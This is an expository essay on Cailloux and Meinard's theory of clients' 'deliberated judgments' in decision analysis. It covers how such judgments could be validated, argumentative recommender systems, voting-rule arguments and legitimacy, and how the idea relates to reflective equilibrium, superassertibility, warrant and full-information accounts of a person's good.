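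Asking people how sure they are would be a poor shortcut. In experiments with more than 4,000 people, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (*When Are Decisions Improvable?*, 2026) found that people who were unsure of a choice often didn't think they could have chosen better. Some doubted that a gamble would turn out well, and others found the options almost equally good. Checks for specific misunderstandings were more reliable but missed many choices that people could have improved. A participant could pass every check and still have overlooked an objection.

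Finally, the experimenters would invite participants back after some weeks, perhaps more than once, and let them raise new objections each time. If someone says at every session that nothing on the list defeats s′, and also rejects other participants' new objections, that would be fair evidence, though not proof, that "I should choose p1 and q2" belongs to their deliberated judgment.

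## What can decision analysts use in practice?

Cailloux and Meinard's test of a model requires the analyst to assume that the client's reactions to a list of arguments meet several conditions. Existing experiments don't show whether people's reactions meet them. Cailloux and Meinard let the analyst treat each condition as an axiom about reasoning, an empirical hypothesis, or a rule that the client agrees to follow.

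### Axioms, hypotheses and rules

An analyst who treats a condition as an axiom assumes it without testing it. Cailloux and Meinard think this suits closure under reinstatement, which they regard as a requirement of rationality. Under this condition, a client who accepts a decisive reply to an objection will also accept a repaired argument that contains the reply. But the politician with the biodiversity budget might accept the reply that voters' preferences are naturally rough and still think the crudeness of the survey defeats the repaired argument. The analyst would then have to give up the axiom or call the politician irrational. Calling the politician irrational would bring back the outside standard that Cailloux and Meinard wanted to avoid, and the case of Jeff at Microsoft suggests that a client can have good reasons for such a refusal.

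Evidence for a hypothesis can come from other people. Cailloux and Meinard suggest using such evidence for the limits on how many replies an argument needs and how far back a chain of objections and replies can go. If researchers found that nearly everyone reacts to the eight biodiversity arguments in the required way, an analyst could presume that a new client would too, as long as S* contains only the arguments available around the time of the decision.

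The researchers would have to count the people who show all the required reactions. If eight reactions are independent and 90 per cent of people show each one, only 43 per cent (0.9⁸) show all eight. This study would cost too much for a decision about one gardener's vegetable patch, but a hospital that offers thousands of patients the same choice might be able to afford it.

Answerability, which limits how far a client may waver over an objection, makes the most natural rule. The client promises not to change their mind because of mood or anything else unrelated to the arguments. The process fails if the client openly takes the promise back, but it could also fail unnoticed. To keep the promise, the house buyer might go on telling the analyst that the noisy street doesn't matter, while thinking after every bad night that it does. The analyst's record would then misstate the buyer's opinion.

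The covering condition requires the list to make every other argument unnecessary. Cailloux and Meinard don't say which treatment suits this condition best. A client can't promise that it holds, because it depends on arguments they haven't heard. They could agree to discuss only the arguments on the list, but the result would then be their judgment on a smaller S*. The most honest choice is probably to treat the condition as a hypothesis and invite people to refute it with new objections.

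### When the conditions fail

If the conditions do not hold, a model that passes the test may still be invalid, but the analyst can use other methods of decision analysis or look directly for decisive arguments.

For example, the surveyor, the builder and the neighbour who discredit one another in a circle break the length condition. Suppose a second surveyor takes dated photographs of every part of the roof. If the client would never find that another argument defeats the one based on these photographs, it is decisive and "the roof is sound" is justifiable, whatever the client thinks of the first three people. To look for a decisive argument, the analyst can ask the client which objection troubles them most, add a reply to the argument, and try the new version on another day.

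This kind of search supports a narrower conclusion than a full test would. It can give the client some reason to think that one proposition is justifiable, but it doesn't show whether a rival proposition is justifiable too. The analyst should therefore report which objections the argument has survived.

### Rechecking old advice

New research can make advice out of date. Theorem 2 implies that if the old list of arguments is still clear and covering, the client's earlier answers remain usable and the analyst only has to find out how the new arguments relate to that list.

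Here are three invented discoveries that might follow the advice about the biodiversity budget:

| New argument | Does the old list still cover the topic? |
|---|---|
| A second survey finds the same priorities, so voters would support the reform | Yes, because the list already contains an undefeated argument for the reform |
| A new valuation method is so precise that the survey now looks even cruder | Yes, if the reply that people's preferences are themselves rough defeats this too |
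| In past referendums, people who ranked biodiversity highly voted against paying for it | No, unless something on the list answers it |

The analyst needs to ask whether each newly discovered argument supports the reform and how it fares against each of the eight old arguments. Cailloux and Meinard mention this as a way to save effort when resources are limited.

The old list must stay clear as well as cover the topic. For instance, a discovery might defeat one of the old replies, and the list might contain an answer to the discovery but no repaired version of the reply. The analyst could check that no new argument ever defeats the decisive arguments behind the advice, and that those arguments always defeat any new argument for a proposition that the advice rejected. The news may also change how the client sees the old arguments, so it would be sensible to repeat a few of the old questions.

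No published study appears to have taken a real client through the whole validation procedure. The politician's interview is hypothetical, and Cailloux and Meinard wrote that the framework would fulfil its promises only if empirical applications followed. In 2023 Cailloux still described the search for usable theories as ongoing. Several related projects use parts of the idea.

### Recommenders that argue with each other

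A recommender system suggests films, books or products to a user. In *Learning argumentative recommenders*, Cailloux (2018) proposes that such a system should aim to suggest the items the user would prefer after considering all the arguments for and against every possible item. Cailloux calls a system with this goal an "argumentative recommender" and offers a way to measure whether a system has reached it.

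LAMSADE's *Stage en Apprentissage statistique* (2024), an advertisement for an internship supervised by Cailloux and Florian Yger, proposes evaluating recommender systems through debate. Designers usually judge a recommender by how well it predicts what a user would find suitable anyway. In the debate, recommenders exchange arguments and counter-arguments about their suggestions, the user acts as judge, and the winner counts as the best system.

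Suppose one system recommends a fast laptop and another a light one. The second system shows the user the objection that the fast laptop's battery lasts only three hours, and the first shows the reply that the user always works at a desk. The user decides whether the reply answers the objection. A conventional system might have correctly predicted that the user would buy the fast laptop, but the user would not have heard about the battery.

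LAMSADE's advertisement suggests that the debates could lead users to options they hadn't considered. They could also make it harder for a system that looks neutral to favour the seller, because other designers could supply counter-arguments. That protection depends on who the other designers are. If the same shop runs both systems, it has no reason to have either one mention that a rival sells the laptop for less.

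Winning a debate is also an imperfect measure of whether a system meets Cailloux's goal. The user hears only the arguments that the two systems produce, and a system can win because its opponent is weak. If both laptops are justifiable choices for the user, the losing system also recommended an appropriate one. Designers would need to vary the opponents and the speaking order, since some people side with whoever spoke last.

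The intern's task was to produce at least one pair of systems that could debate. The intern could build new systems or adapt existing recommenders that explain their suggestions, using collaborative filtering, which infers a user's tastes from other users' choices.

### Arguments about voting rules

A group making a joint decision needs a voting rule, and its members may disagree about which one. Theorists have found arguments for and against most rules, but they usually write for readers who know the mathematics. *Arguing about Voting Rules* (Cailloux and Endriss, 2016) proposes a logic-based language that expresses these arguments in terms of concrete elections. A computer can use this language to derive a justification for a particular result, or to help a group argue about which rule to adopt. The paper's main case study is the Borda rule, which gives each option points according to its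 place in each voter's ranking.

An invented election shows what such a justification could look like. Five committee members rank three options, and an option gets two points for each first place, one for each second and none for a third.

| Members | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | a | b | c |
| 2 | c | b | a |
| 1 | b | a | c |

Option a gets 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 points, b gets 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, and c gets 2 × 2 = 4. So b wins, although it has the fewest first places. A member who finds this odd could read the following argument:

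1. Take one member who ranks the options a, b, c and one who ranks them c, b, a. Their rankings are exact opposites, so they cancel out and all three options tie.
2. The same is true of the second such pair.
3. The remaining member puts b first.
4. If some members leave all three options tied and the others favour b, the whole committee should choose b.

A supporter of plurality voting, which counts only first places, would reject step 1. Under that rule, two members with opposite rankings produce a tie between a and c, and b loses because neither ranks it first. The committee can now focus on whether b should tie with a and c when only those two members vote.

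Another election gives an argument against the Borda rule. Suppose three members rank the options a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a. Under the Borda rule, b beats a by 7 points to 6, although a majority ranks a first. If c drops out, a beats b by 3 to 2, so the winner depends on whether the list includes an option that has no chance of winning. Someone convinced by the first example might change their mind after seeing this one. A computer that produced only the first would give a persuasive but one-sided case for the Borda rule, so an analyst who wants to know the committee members' deliberated judgments should show them both examples.

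### Turning a scoring model into words

Many analysts already use models that score options on several criteria and add up the weighted scores. To find out whether a client endorses the result, they need to express the model as arguments. Cailloux and Meinard suggest drawing on work by Labreuche, who in 2011 published a general framework for explaining the results of such models, and on a similar project by Carenini and Moore.

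Here is an invented example of the task. A client is choosing between two flats:

| | Weight | Flat A | Flat B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commute | 0.5 | 8 | 5 |
| Light | 0.3 | 6 | 6 |
| Size | 0.2 | 3 | 9 |
| Weighted total | | 6.4 | 6.1 |

An explanation that listed every number would be accurate but hard to judge. A better one would leave out light, because the flats are equal on it, and mention the weights, because flat B has the higher unweighted average. It might read: "Flat B scores higher on average, but flat A is better for you because its shorter commute matters more than flat B's extra space." The client can object to this directly, for example by saying they will soon work from home.

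The explanation should also mention that a small change in the weights could reverse the recommendation. If the weight of light stays at 0.3 and the commute has weight w, size has weight 0.7 − w. Flat A then wins only if 3w > 6(0.7 − w), which means w > 0.47. Lowering the commute's weight from 0.5 to 0.45 would therefore reverse the recommendation.

Even a clear explanation may not give anyone a reason to accept a decision. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explanations, which describe how a decision came about, from justifications, which give reasons meant to make it acceptable. In one of its examples, a bank's model estimates the probability that an applicant will fail to repay a loan. It starts from a base value of 0.4, adds 0.2 for low income and 0.3 for recent defaults, and subtracts 0.1 for a stable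 job. The total is 0.8, so the bank refuses the loan. This calculation shows the applicant how the model reached its estimate, but doesn't justify counting a low income against them.

The bank is the analyst's client in this case, and may be entirely satisfied with the model. Tajouri and colleagues argue that the person who receives the decision must also find it justified.

### Justifying the analyst's norms

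Different norms can lead to different advice from the same facts. Suppose the official stationing ambulances has only one, to serve a town of 900 people and a village of 100.

| Station | Wait in the town | Wait in the village | Average wait per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the town | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| Between the two | 15 minutes | 20 minutes | 15.5 minutes |

An analyst who minimises the average wait will recommend the town, while one who minimises the longest wait will recommend the place in between, and the choice between these norms doesn't follow from the figures.

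According to Meinard and Cailloux, many writers promote particular norms, but few have studied how an analyst should decide which ones to adopt. Their paper sets out requirements that a justification must meet to support a norm. It also gives practical rules for the analyst and the decision-maker to decide together whether to adopt the norm in a given case. Meinard and Tsoukiàs draw on this work for their proposal that the analyst actively seek counter-arguments. In the ambulance case, the analyst would ask the villagers what they think of the average wait as a standard.

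Meinard and Tsoukiàs consider the objection that "actively seek" is too vague, since an analyst might search for five minutes and stop. They reply that the vagueness would be a serious flaw only if analysts were aiming for an absolute justification that answers every possible counter-argument, which nobody can achieve. In their view, the analyst should look for the best justification available locally and treat it as provisional. This is reasonable, but it doesn't tell the analyst when to stop. Whom the analyst asks probably matters more than how long they spend, since an hour with the villagers is more likely to produce a serious objection than a week with the official's own staff.

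### Legitimacy and the people affected

Meinard and Tsoukiàs distinguish the validity of decision support from its legitimacy. Validity concerns the analyst and the client. The model should conform to accepted theory, answer the client's questions and be usable. This sense of validity is broader than the technical one, in which a model is valid if it identifies the client's deliberated judgment. Legitimacy also concerns the organisation, its culture and history, and the people the decision affects.

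They define decision support as legitimate if someone produces a justification for it that actually convinces the analyst's interlocutors and is organised around an active search for counter-arguments, as many and as diverse as possible. This search is meant to guard against manipulation.

Legitimacy requires more than the client's own acceptance. The official's deliberated judgment takes account of the villagers' arguments, but only the official's reactions determine which ones succeed. The official could hear the villagers out, decide that the average wait matters more, and reach a valid deliberated judgment in favour of the town. For the advice to be legitimate, its justification would also have to convince the villagers, if they count among the interlocutors.

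Deciding who must accept a justification is an old problem in political philosophy. John Rawls held that justifications should be acceptable to all "reasonable" citizens, and left it to those citizens to define "reasonable". Meinard and Tsoukiàs think this doesn't solve the problem, because many opposed groups could call themselves reasonable. They argue instead that a justification will by definition convince everyone if it has been effectively defended against every counter-argument found in a sufficiently thorough search.

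This works only if an effective defence is one that every objector accepts. The villagers may understand the official's reply and still reject it, because they would wait 30 minutes for an ambulance. If the official chooses the other station, the townspeople can object that their wait has tripled. Perhaps no justification would convince both groups, in which case neither plan would be fully legitimate. The definition is more useful for comparing justifications, since one may answer more of the affected people's objections than another.

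Meinard and Tsoukiàs apply their theory to COMPAS, a scoring tool that American judges have used in decisions about defendants. Critics call it racially unfair, but fairness has several formal definitions, many of them incompatible, so the tool's defenders can appeal to fairness too. Meinard and Tsoukiàs think the problem is that the tool imposes one conception of fairness without discussion, and the people it affects get no answer to their criticisms. Anyone who wanted to make the tool legitimate would have to look for those criticisms, answer them, and if necessary change the tool or the procedure around it.

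The client's power is another reason not to rely on their acceptance alone. Meinard (2023), in *Power and distortions of decision support*, gives the example of a developer who, as the client, pays an expert to assess a project's environmental impact, and describes the result as power crushing knowledge. In another example, a local administration commissions a wetland management plan, a water agency provides funding and tools, and power distorts the knowledge that goes into the plan. The client might be happy with the advice in both cases. Meinard also describes the opposite problem, where the expert's knowledge gives them power over the client, as when a physician treats a fracture.

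Seeking objections from everyone creates practical difficulties. Meinard and Tsoukiàs warn that a justification that answers every objection could become too long and complicated to understand. Analysts also tend to deal with representatives, such as elected officials or trade unionists, and convincing them doesn't necessarily convince the people they represent. And analysts rely on databases, software and reports from earlier projects, which may contain choices that nobody has justified to the people now affected. In the ambulance case, the travel times might come from a summer road survey, and perhaps only the villagers know that the road floods in winter.

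## What does the idea contribute to philosophy?

Long before Cailloux and Meinard defined deliberated judgments, philosophers were asking which opinions would survive every criticism. Some wanted to explain what justifies a belief, while others wanted to explain what makes a statement true or what is good for a person. Cailloux and Meinard say their idea draws on one of these accounts, reflective equilibrium.

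### Reflective equilibrium

Nelson Goodman introduced the idea to explain how people can justify rules of inference (Beisbart and Brun, 2024, *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*). He advised changing a rule that licenses an inference we can't accept, and rejecting an inference that breaks a rule we aren't willing to change. John Rawls later named the idea reflective equilibrium and applied the same method to moral principles and moral judgments to defend his theory of justice.

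Suppose someone believes that doctors should always save as many lives as possible, but also that a surgeon must not kill one healthy person to give the organs to five patients. They could resolve the conflict by restricting the principle or by changing their mind about the surgeon. *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025) describes the key idea as a back and forth of this kind, in which people adjust their commitments and their theory to each other until they reach an equilibrium. A judgment can be as general as a principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes Rawls's view that people have considered judgments at all levels of generality. The difference is that judgments are the views a person actually holds, while principles are an attempt to represent that person's outlook.

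Drawing on Goodman and Rawls, Cailloux and Meinard think an opinion is in some sense a person's true opinion if the person has revised it in response to new arguments until no further arguments change it. They add in a footnote that they don't claim to capture everything Goodman and Rawls meant.

Cailloux and Meinard leave out the mutual adjustment of principles and particular judgments. Their definition treats both as propositions in the topic and doesn't require them to fit together. If one decisive argument supports the principle about saving lives and another supports the verdict on the surgeon, the deliberated judgment contains both, even if they conflict. Rawls would expect this person to go on thinking. For Cailloux and Meinard, the conflict matters only if the client thinks it defeats one of the arguments. Someone might argue that the principle can't be right because it would permit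 the killing. If this convinces the client in even one perspective, the argument for the principle isn't decisive. It is therefore up to the client, not the analyst, whether the judgments have to be coherent.

### A formal model of the adjustment

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the method into a model that a computer can run. An agent in the model has a set of commitments, which are the sentences the agent accepts, and a theory, which is a set of principles. Deductive arguments connect the sentences. Beisbart and colleagues score each combination of commitments and theory on three measures:

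| Measure | What lowers the score |
|---|---|
| Account | Commitments that contradict the theory or don't follow from it, and consequences of the theory that the agent isn't committed to |
| Systematicity | Having many principles, or principles with few consequences |
| Faithfulness | Denying or dropping commitments the agent started with |

The overall score, Z, is a weighted sum:

Z = α_A × account + α_S × systematicity + α_F × faithfulness, where the three weights add up to 1.

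The philosopher Richard Brandt complained that reflective equilibrium is too conservative. Beisbart and colleagues answer that this depends on the weights given to the three measures. Their examples use weights of 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10. Suppose an agent could keep every initial commitment and score 0.9, 0.6 and 1 on the measures, or drop one commitment and score 1, 1 and 0.6 (these scores are invented). With the weights from their examples, keeping everything gives Z = 0.745 and dropping the commitment gives 0.96, so the agent would drop it. With weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the totals would be 0.95 and 0.68, and the agent would keep everything.

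The agent improves the score, Z, in alternating steps. The agent picks the theory that gives the highest Z with the current commitments, then the commitments that give the highest Z with that theory, and repeats this until neither step changes anything. The process always ends, because there are finitely many combinations of theory and commitments and the score never falls. The agent has reached a full reflective equilibrium if no other combination scores higher and the theory implies all the agent's commitments and nothing else.

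One example uses seven sentences, here called P1 to P7. P1 implies P3, P4, P5 and the negation of P6. P2 implies P5, P6, P7 and the negation of P4. The agent starts out committed to P3, P4, P5, P6 and P7.

| Step | The agent's choice |
|---|---|
| 1. New theory | P2 and P3 |
| 2. New commitments | P2, P3, P5, P6, P7, not-P1, not-P4 |
| 3. New theory | P2 |
| 4. New commitments | P2, P5, P6, P7, not-P1, not-P4 |
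| 5 and 6 | No change |

The agent gives up P4 because it contradicts P2. P3 contradicts nothing, but leaving it out makes the theory simpler. The theory then no longer implies P3, so the agent drops that commitment too. At step 1, the theory consisting of P1 and P7 would have scored just as well, so the computer chose at random. Choosing P1 and P7 instead can lead to an equilibrium in which the agent accepts P1 and rejects P6.

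The same person's deliberated judgment would instead contain both P1 and P2 if decisive arguments supported both, so nobody would have to pick one at random. It would also contain P3 as long as a decisive argument supported it. The health client might not want a scar, and this opinion might not follow from any principle they hold. In the model, such an opinion lowers the score for account. For Cailloux and Meinard, it is as good as any other opinion unless the client thinks isolated opinions are suspect.

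The initial commitments also matter less to a deliberated judgment. The model rewards the agent for keeping them, whereas Cailloux and Meinard define it without reference to what the client thought at the start. The client's first opinion can still affect the judgment, but only through how they react to arguments.

The two formal accounts also differ about stability. Beisbart and colleagues fix the sentences and the arguments that connect them before the process starts. An equilibrium is stable because neither kind of revision would change it, but a new argument could still upset it, for example by showing that P2 implies something the agent finds absurd. So the model includes the mutual adjustment that Cailloux and Meinard leave out, but lacks the resistance to new arguments that Cailloux and Meinard took from Goodman and Rawls. Nobody has yet combined the two, though it seems possible to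 do so by requiring an equilibrium to survive whatever arguments are added.

Beisbart and colleagues distinguish the state an agent should aim for from the process of reaching it, and find that the process can fail. In 500 simulations with random starting points, 95 per cent ended in a state with the highest possible score, and about 71 per cent ended in one that was also a full equilibrium. When they varied the weights instead, the figures were 88 and about 57 per cent. Both sets of simulations used the same seven sentences. A later technical report, *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, describes tests of four versions of the model across a broad range of weights and starting points.

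The idea raises the question of whether an opinion is justified by how a person reached it or by the state they end up in. Beisbart and colleagues lean towards the end state but leave the matter open. Cailloux and Meinard's definition doesn't refer to a process, so a client who guessed the right treatment would have picked a justifiable proposition, just like one who spent a year reading first.

Neither approach guarantees that people will agree. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a model in which every agent is certain to reach an equilibrium, and found it surprisingly difficult for a community to converge on a small number of equilibria. Deliberated judgments could vary just as much from person to person, since the same argument may be decisive for one person and have no effect on another.

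### Superassertibility and warrant

Two other accounts come closer to the definition of a decisive argument. Crispin Wright, who works on theories of truth, uses the term "superassertible". According to Wright (1998), in *Truth*, a proposition is superassertible if someone investigating it could reach a state of information that justifies accepting it, and the justification would persist however much more relevant information they acquired. The definitions have the same logical form:

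- t is superassertible if there is an attainable state of information I such that, for every enlargement I′ of I, t is justified in I′.
- t is justifiable if there is an argument s for t such that, for every argument s′ in S* and every perspective p, s′ doesn't trump s in p.

The other account is John Pollock's. In *The Theoretical Basis*, Pollock calls a conclusion "justified" at a stage of reasoning if an undefeated argument supports it at that stage, and "warranted" if an undefeated argument supports it when the reasoner takes into account every argument that the given premises, reasons and rules of inference allow. *Justification and Defeat* describes warrant as "justification in the limit", and it is often called ideal warrant. The set of all possible arguments plays the same role as S* on its idealised reading.

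| | Superassertible | Warranted | Justifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| What determines whether an objection succeeds? | Recognised standards of justification | Fixed rules of reasoning | The client's reactions |
| Can a separate reply rescue a defeated argument? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What if t and not-t have equally good support? | Normally neither qualifies | Neither qualifies | Both can qualify |

The weather example shows the difference that replies make. A person knows that the forecast predicts rain (s1), that forecasts are often wrong (s2), and that they are right more often than wrong (s3). If no further information would ever upset the prediction, then "it will rain tomorrow" is superassertible, because Wright's definition requires only that the person's justification persist from a good state of information onward. But s1 still isn't decisive, because a decisive argument also has to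 withstand objections in earlier, less informed perspectives.

Pollock's 1987 method, which Prakken and Horty describe in *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument*, makes the comparison more exact. Every argument that doesn't defeat itself is "in" at level 0. At each later level, an argument is "in" if no argument that was "in" at the previous level defeats it. An argument is ultimately undefeated if it is "in" at every level from some point on.

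| Level | Arguments that are in |
|---|---|
| 0 | s1, s2, s3 |
| 1 | s3 |
| 2 | s1, s3 |
| 3 and above | s1, s3 |

Dung later proved that this method gives his grounded extension if no argument defeats itself, so it also accepts s1. If "defeats" means "trumps in at least one perspective", the decisive arguments are exactly those that are "in" at level 1.

Pollock's own rules for defeat are different, however. In an example from his *Defeasible Reasoning*, Jones comes into a windowless room and reports that it is raining, and then Smith, who is just as reliable, reports that it isn't. Pollock thinks the listener should believe neither, because each report is a reason to deny the other and so the two arguments defeat each other. Cailloux and Meinard would let the listener keep both claims, as with the two conflicting forecasts.

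The difference is larger in a lottery. In a fair lottery with a million tickets, one ticket must win, but for each ticket there is an equally good argument that it will lose. Pollock concludes that people shouldn't believe that any particular ticket will lose, only that it very probably will. For Cailloux and Meinard, the answer depends on the client. A client who thinks nothing defeats any of these arguments has a million justifiable propositions that can't all be true.

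Pollock proved that no mechanical procedure can list all the warranted conclusions in every case. He therefore requires only that, for each conclusion, the reasoner eventually reach a stage after which it always counts the conclusion as justified if it is warranted, and never does if it isn't. No mechanical reasoner can meet even this standard for deliberated judgments in general. Take the earlier example of a program that prints lines from time to time, where t is justifiable exactly when the printing eventually stops. If a reasoner met Pollock's standard, a programmer could write a program that runs the reasoner on the program itself and prints a line at each step where the reasoner's current answer is "justifiable". If the reasoner settled on "justifiable", the printing would go on forever, so t wouldn't be justifiable and the reasoner would be wrong. If it settled on "not justifiable",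 the printing would stop, so t would be justifiable and the reasoner would again be wrong.

Wright also used superassertibility as an account of what truth consists in for some subjects. To serve as truth, a property must satisfy certain basic principles. One is that a true proposition is always true. Being justifiable satisfies this principle on the idealised reading of S*, but not on the pragmatic reading, where new arguments can change the verdict. Another principle is that a proposition and its negation aren't both true. Being justifiable can violate this one on either reading, as the two forecasts show, so "justifiable" can't mean "true", even for a single person.

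Some truths may also leave no evidence. Hoffmann's example, in *Truth, Superassertability, and Conceivability*, is that a black hole contains a certain kind and amount of matter, which nobody outside could ever discover. Hoffmann also argues that a statement could stay justified however our information improved and still be false. Edwards (1996), in *Anti-realist truth and concepts of superassertibility*, objects that Wright overlooks the many tests that can give the wrong result even in ideal conditions. Wright allows for part of this by limiting the proposal to subjects where truth depends on the available evidence. Whether a client should care more about comfort than about speed of recovery may be such a subject, but tomorrow's weather isn't, so a client's deliberated judgment about whether it will rain can be wrong.

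### What a fully informed person would want

Other philosophers have used idealised opinions to define what is good for a person. In 1979 Brandt proposed calling a desire rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to all the relevant facts, a process he called "cognitive psychotherapy". In 1986 Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what a fully informed and rational version of them would want their actual self to want. In Railton's example, a homesick traveller named Lonnie craves milk without knowing that he is dehydrated. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to have clear fluids instead.

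These accounts appeal because people's actual desires can mislead them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and would be unhappy together. Cailloux and Meinard could handle her case with the proposition "I should marry him". An argument she has never heard, about how the two of them would get on, might defeat her reasons for the marriage.

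Philosophers raised a series of objections to full-information accounts in the 1980s and 1990s. Each objection needs a separate answer before it can count for or against deliberated judgments.

Connie Rosati argued that a fully informed version of a person might be so different that the actual person would have no reason to defer to it. Someone who knew in detail what it was like to live as a monk, a soldier and a parent of six might have a personality we wouldn't recognise. Cailloux and Meinard can reply that they don't invent an improved person, because a decisive argument must withstand objections in every perspective the client could have, including the present one. The analyst could show the argument to the client today, and no objection would defeat it in the client's eyes.

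Under this definition, a much-changed future self can stop an argument from being decisive but can't make a proposition justifiable on its own. Suppose that after reading a thousand books on philosophy, the health client would despise comfort and think that every argument based on it fails. From that perspective, an objection trumps "choose the drug because it is more comfortable", so the argument isn't decisive, even if the client will never read the books. An argument that persuades only the client who has read all the books isn't decisive either if the present client accepts an objection to it. Rosati's objection therefore has less force here, although the deliberated judgment may contain very little as a result. Cailloux and Meinard don't say how much a person can change before a perspective no longer counts as that person's.

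David Sobel raised a different problem in 1994. To compare possible lives, a fully informed person would have to know what each was like from the inside, and one person may not be able to hold all of that knowledge at once. For example, part of what it is like to live in a closed religious community may be not knowing the alternatives. The definition of a decisive argument avoids this problem because it compares arguments in pairs. It refers to many reactions the client could have at different times, so the client never has to keep all of S* in mind.

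The answer is less complete than it looks. If an argument for surgery faces a thousand different objections, a decisive version may need a thousand replies. If each reply took a page, the argument would be too long for most people to remember, and it isn't clear what it would mean to say how they would react to it. A reader might lose track on page 400 and accept an objection answered on page 12. Pollock makes a related point about theories of rationality that concern only ideal agents. He says that people come to philosophy wondering what they should believe and do, given their cognitive limitations.

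Experience poses a separate difficulty because no sentence can fully convey the taste of pineapple to someone who has never tried it. In Cailloux and Meinard's ranking example, S* consists of English sentences. Their broad definition of an argument might allow a slice of pineapple to count as one, or having tasted it could be part of a perspective. Either way, the client's possible reactions would have to include those of someone who has lived as a monk, and Sobel's question about what a single life can contain would arise again.

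David Velleman and Don Loeb argued that full information may not lead to a single result. Velleman objected to Brandt that the same facts can be represented in different ways, such as in a table of figures or a film, and that the choice may affect what a person wants. Loeb argued that the order in which a person learns the facts can also matter, because earlier facts can influence how they take later ones. If different routes to full information lead to different desires, there is no single answer to what the person would want.

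The 2020 definition doesn't treat any one order of hearing arguments as the right one. Suppose someone is thinking of moving to the country. Argument a, about clean air, persuades them to move if they hear it before argument b, about loneliness. If they hear b first, they think it defeats a. Because b trumps a in that perspective, a isn't decisive, whichever argument the person actually hears first. Different wordings count as different arguments, so to be decisive an argument also has to withstand the most moving version of every objection. Cailloux's later definition, based on sequences of arguments, allows at most one deliberated preference per person.

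If a person's conclusion depends on the order in which they consider the arguments, Brandt's and Railton's accounts may give several conflicting answers, while Cailloux and Meinard's tends to give none. Giving no answer is more honest than picking an order arbitrarily. But if order and wording matter as much as framing experiments suggest, few arguments will be decisive, and an analyst will often have nothing to report.

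### Why should the idealised view have authority?

Even if every client had a clear deliberated judgment, someone could ask why it should count for more than what the client thinks now. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) gives one reason. If whatever a person now approves of were automatically right for them, they could never be mistaken and would have no reason to reflect. Cailloux and Meinard allow for such mistakes by distinguishing what a client accepts from what is justifiable for them.

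In *Why idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked for a better reason to count the responses a person would have if informed, rather than the ones they actually have. Good conditions usually matter because they make a response more likely to be accurate. We prefer a thermometer that nobody has left in the sun because it is more likely to show the real temperature, which doesn't depend on the thermometer. The philosophers Enoch criticises can't answer in this way. They hold that a person's responses make something good or give them a reason to do it, so there is no independent fact for the responses to get right. If their only reason for idealising is that actual responses give embarrassing results, the idealisation looks ad hoc.

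Sobel replied with cases like the unhappy marriage. The woman wants to marry her sweetheart because she is wrong about what life with him would be like. Better information lets her respond to the life she would actually get, and her response still determines whether that life is good for her. Others compare reasons with colours. Even if being red consists in looking red to people, we can specify daylight and normal eyesight without supposing that redness exists independently of how things look. Dale Dorsey argues that the view that a person's attitudes determine their good itself requires idealising those attitudes, though not in the way most of its defenders suppose. In his rejoinder to Sobel, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch repeats the complaint that these philosophers privilege some responses over others.

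Sobel's reply seems right about facts, but it may not justify everything philosophers include in ideal conditions, such as perfect vividness or error-free reasoning.

Cailloux and Meinard are in a somewhat better position than the philosophers Enoch had in mind. For some topics, such as tomorrow's weather, they can give the natural answer, because hearing more arguments generally helps people get the facts right. For questions about what to value, they can appeal to the fact that the client already gives reasons. A client who chooses surgery "because it cures more patients" wouldn't want to rely on that reason if the figures were false or if curing more patients had nothing to do with their own case. The client therefore has grounds, by their own standards, to prefer the opinion they would hold after hearing these objections. This fits the idea of rationality that Cailloux and Meinard take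 from Habermas.

The same answer doesn't work for a client who just wants surgery and offers no reason. Nor does it explain why every perspective should count. The client who panics at three in the morning would probably say the next day that the panic had no bearing on the choice of surgery, yet an objection that succeeds only during the panic still counts. Cailloux and Meinard idealise the arguments but leave the person as they are, moods included. This lets them avoid saying which moods are good, but it gives some reactions an authority that the client would reject.

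### Fallacies that no argument can dislodge

A more serious problem arises when a client's bad reasoning persists. Suppose a roulette wheel has landed on black ten times in a row, and a gambler concludes that red is now more likely than black. The wheel has 18 red numbers, 18 black numbers and a zero, so the chance of each colour is still 18/37, or about 49 per cent. Friends explain that earlier spins don't affect later ones, show the gambler records of thousands of spins and write a computer simulation. The gambler understands all of this but never thinks that any of it defeats the argument from the streak.

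If this is true of every possible objection in every possible perspective, the argument from the streak is decisive, and "red is more likely than black" is justifiable for the gambler. If the gambler also thinks that the streak always defeats every argument for equal chances, "red and black are equally likely" is untenable, so the deliberated judgment contains only the false proposition of the two.

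Cailloux and Meinard rule out outside criteria, so only the client's reactions count. Their definition therefore can't distinguish an argument that survives because it is sound from one that survives because the client is stubborn or can't follow the objection.

Fallacies of this kind may be rare on the idealised reading of S*. The gambler would have to resist the best explanation anyone could ever devise, including one that starts with coin tosses and takes a month. A single moment of insight would show that the argument from the streak isn't decisive. On the pragmatic reading, the gambler has to resist only the explanations available at the time, which is much easier.

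The same strictness that makes it hard for a fallacy to be decisive also lets it disqualify a good argument by defeating it just once. Suppose a more sensible gambler almost always understands that past spins don't affect the next one, but after a few drinks thinks that the streak defeats this argument. The good argument then isn't decisive. A longer version might explain why streaks are misleading, but it would also have to hold up when the gambler has been drinking. If no argument for equal chances does, the true proposition that the chances are equal isn't justifiable for this gambler either.

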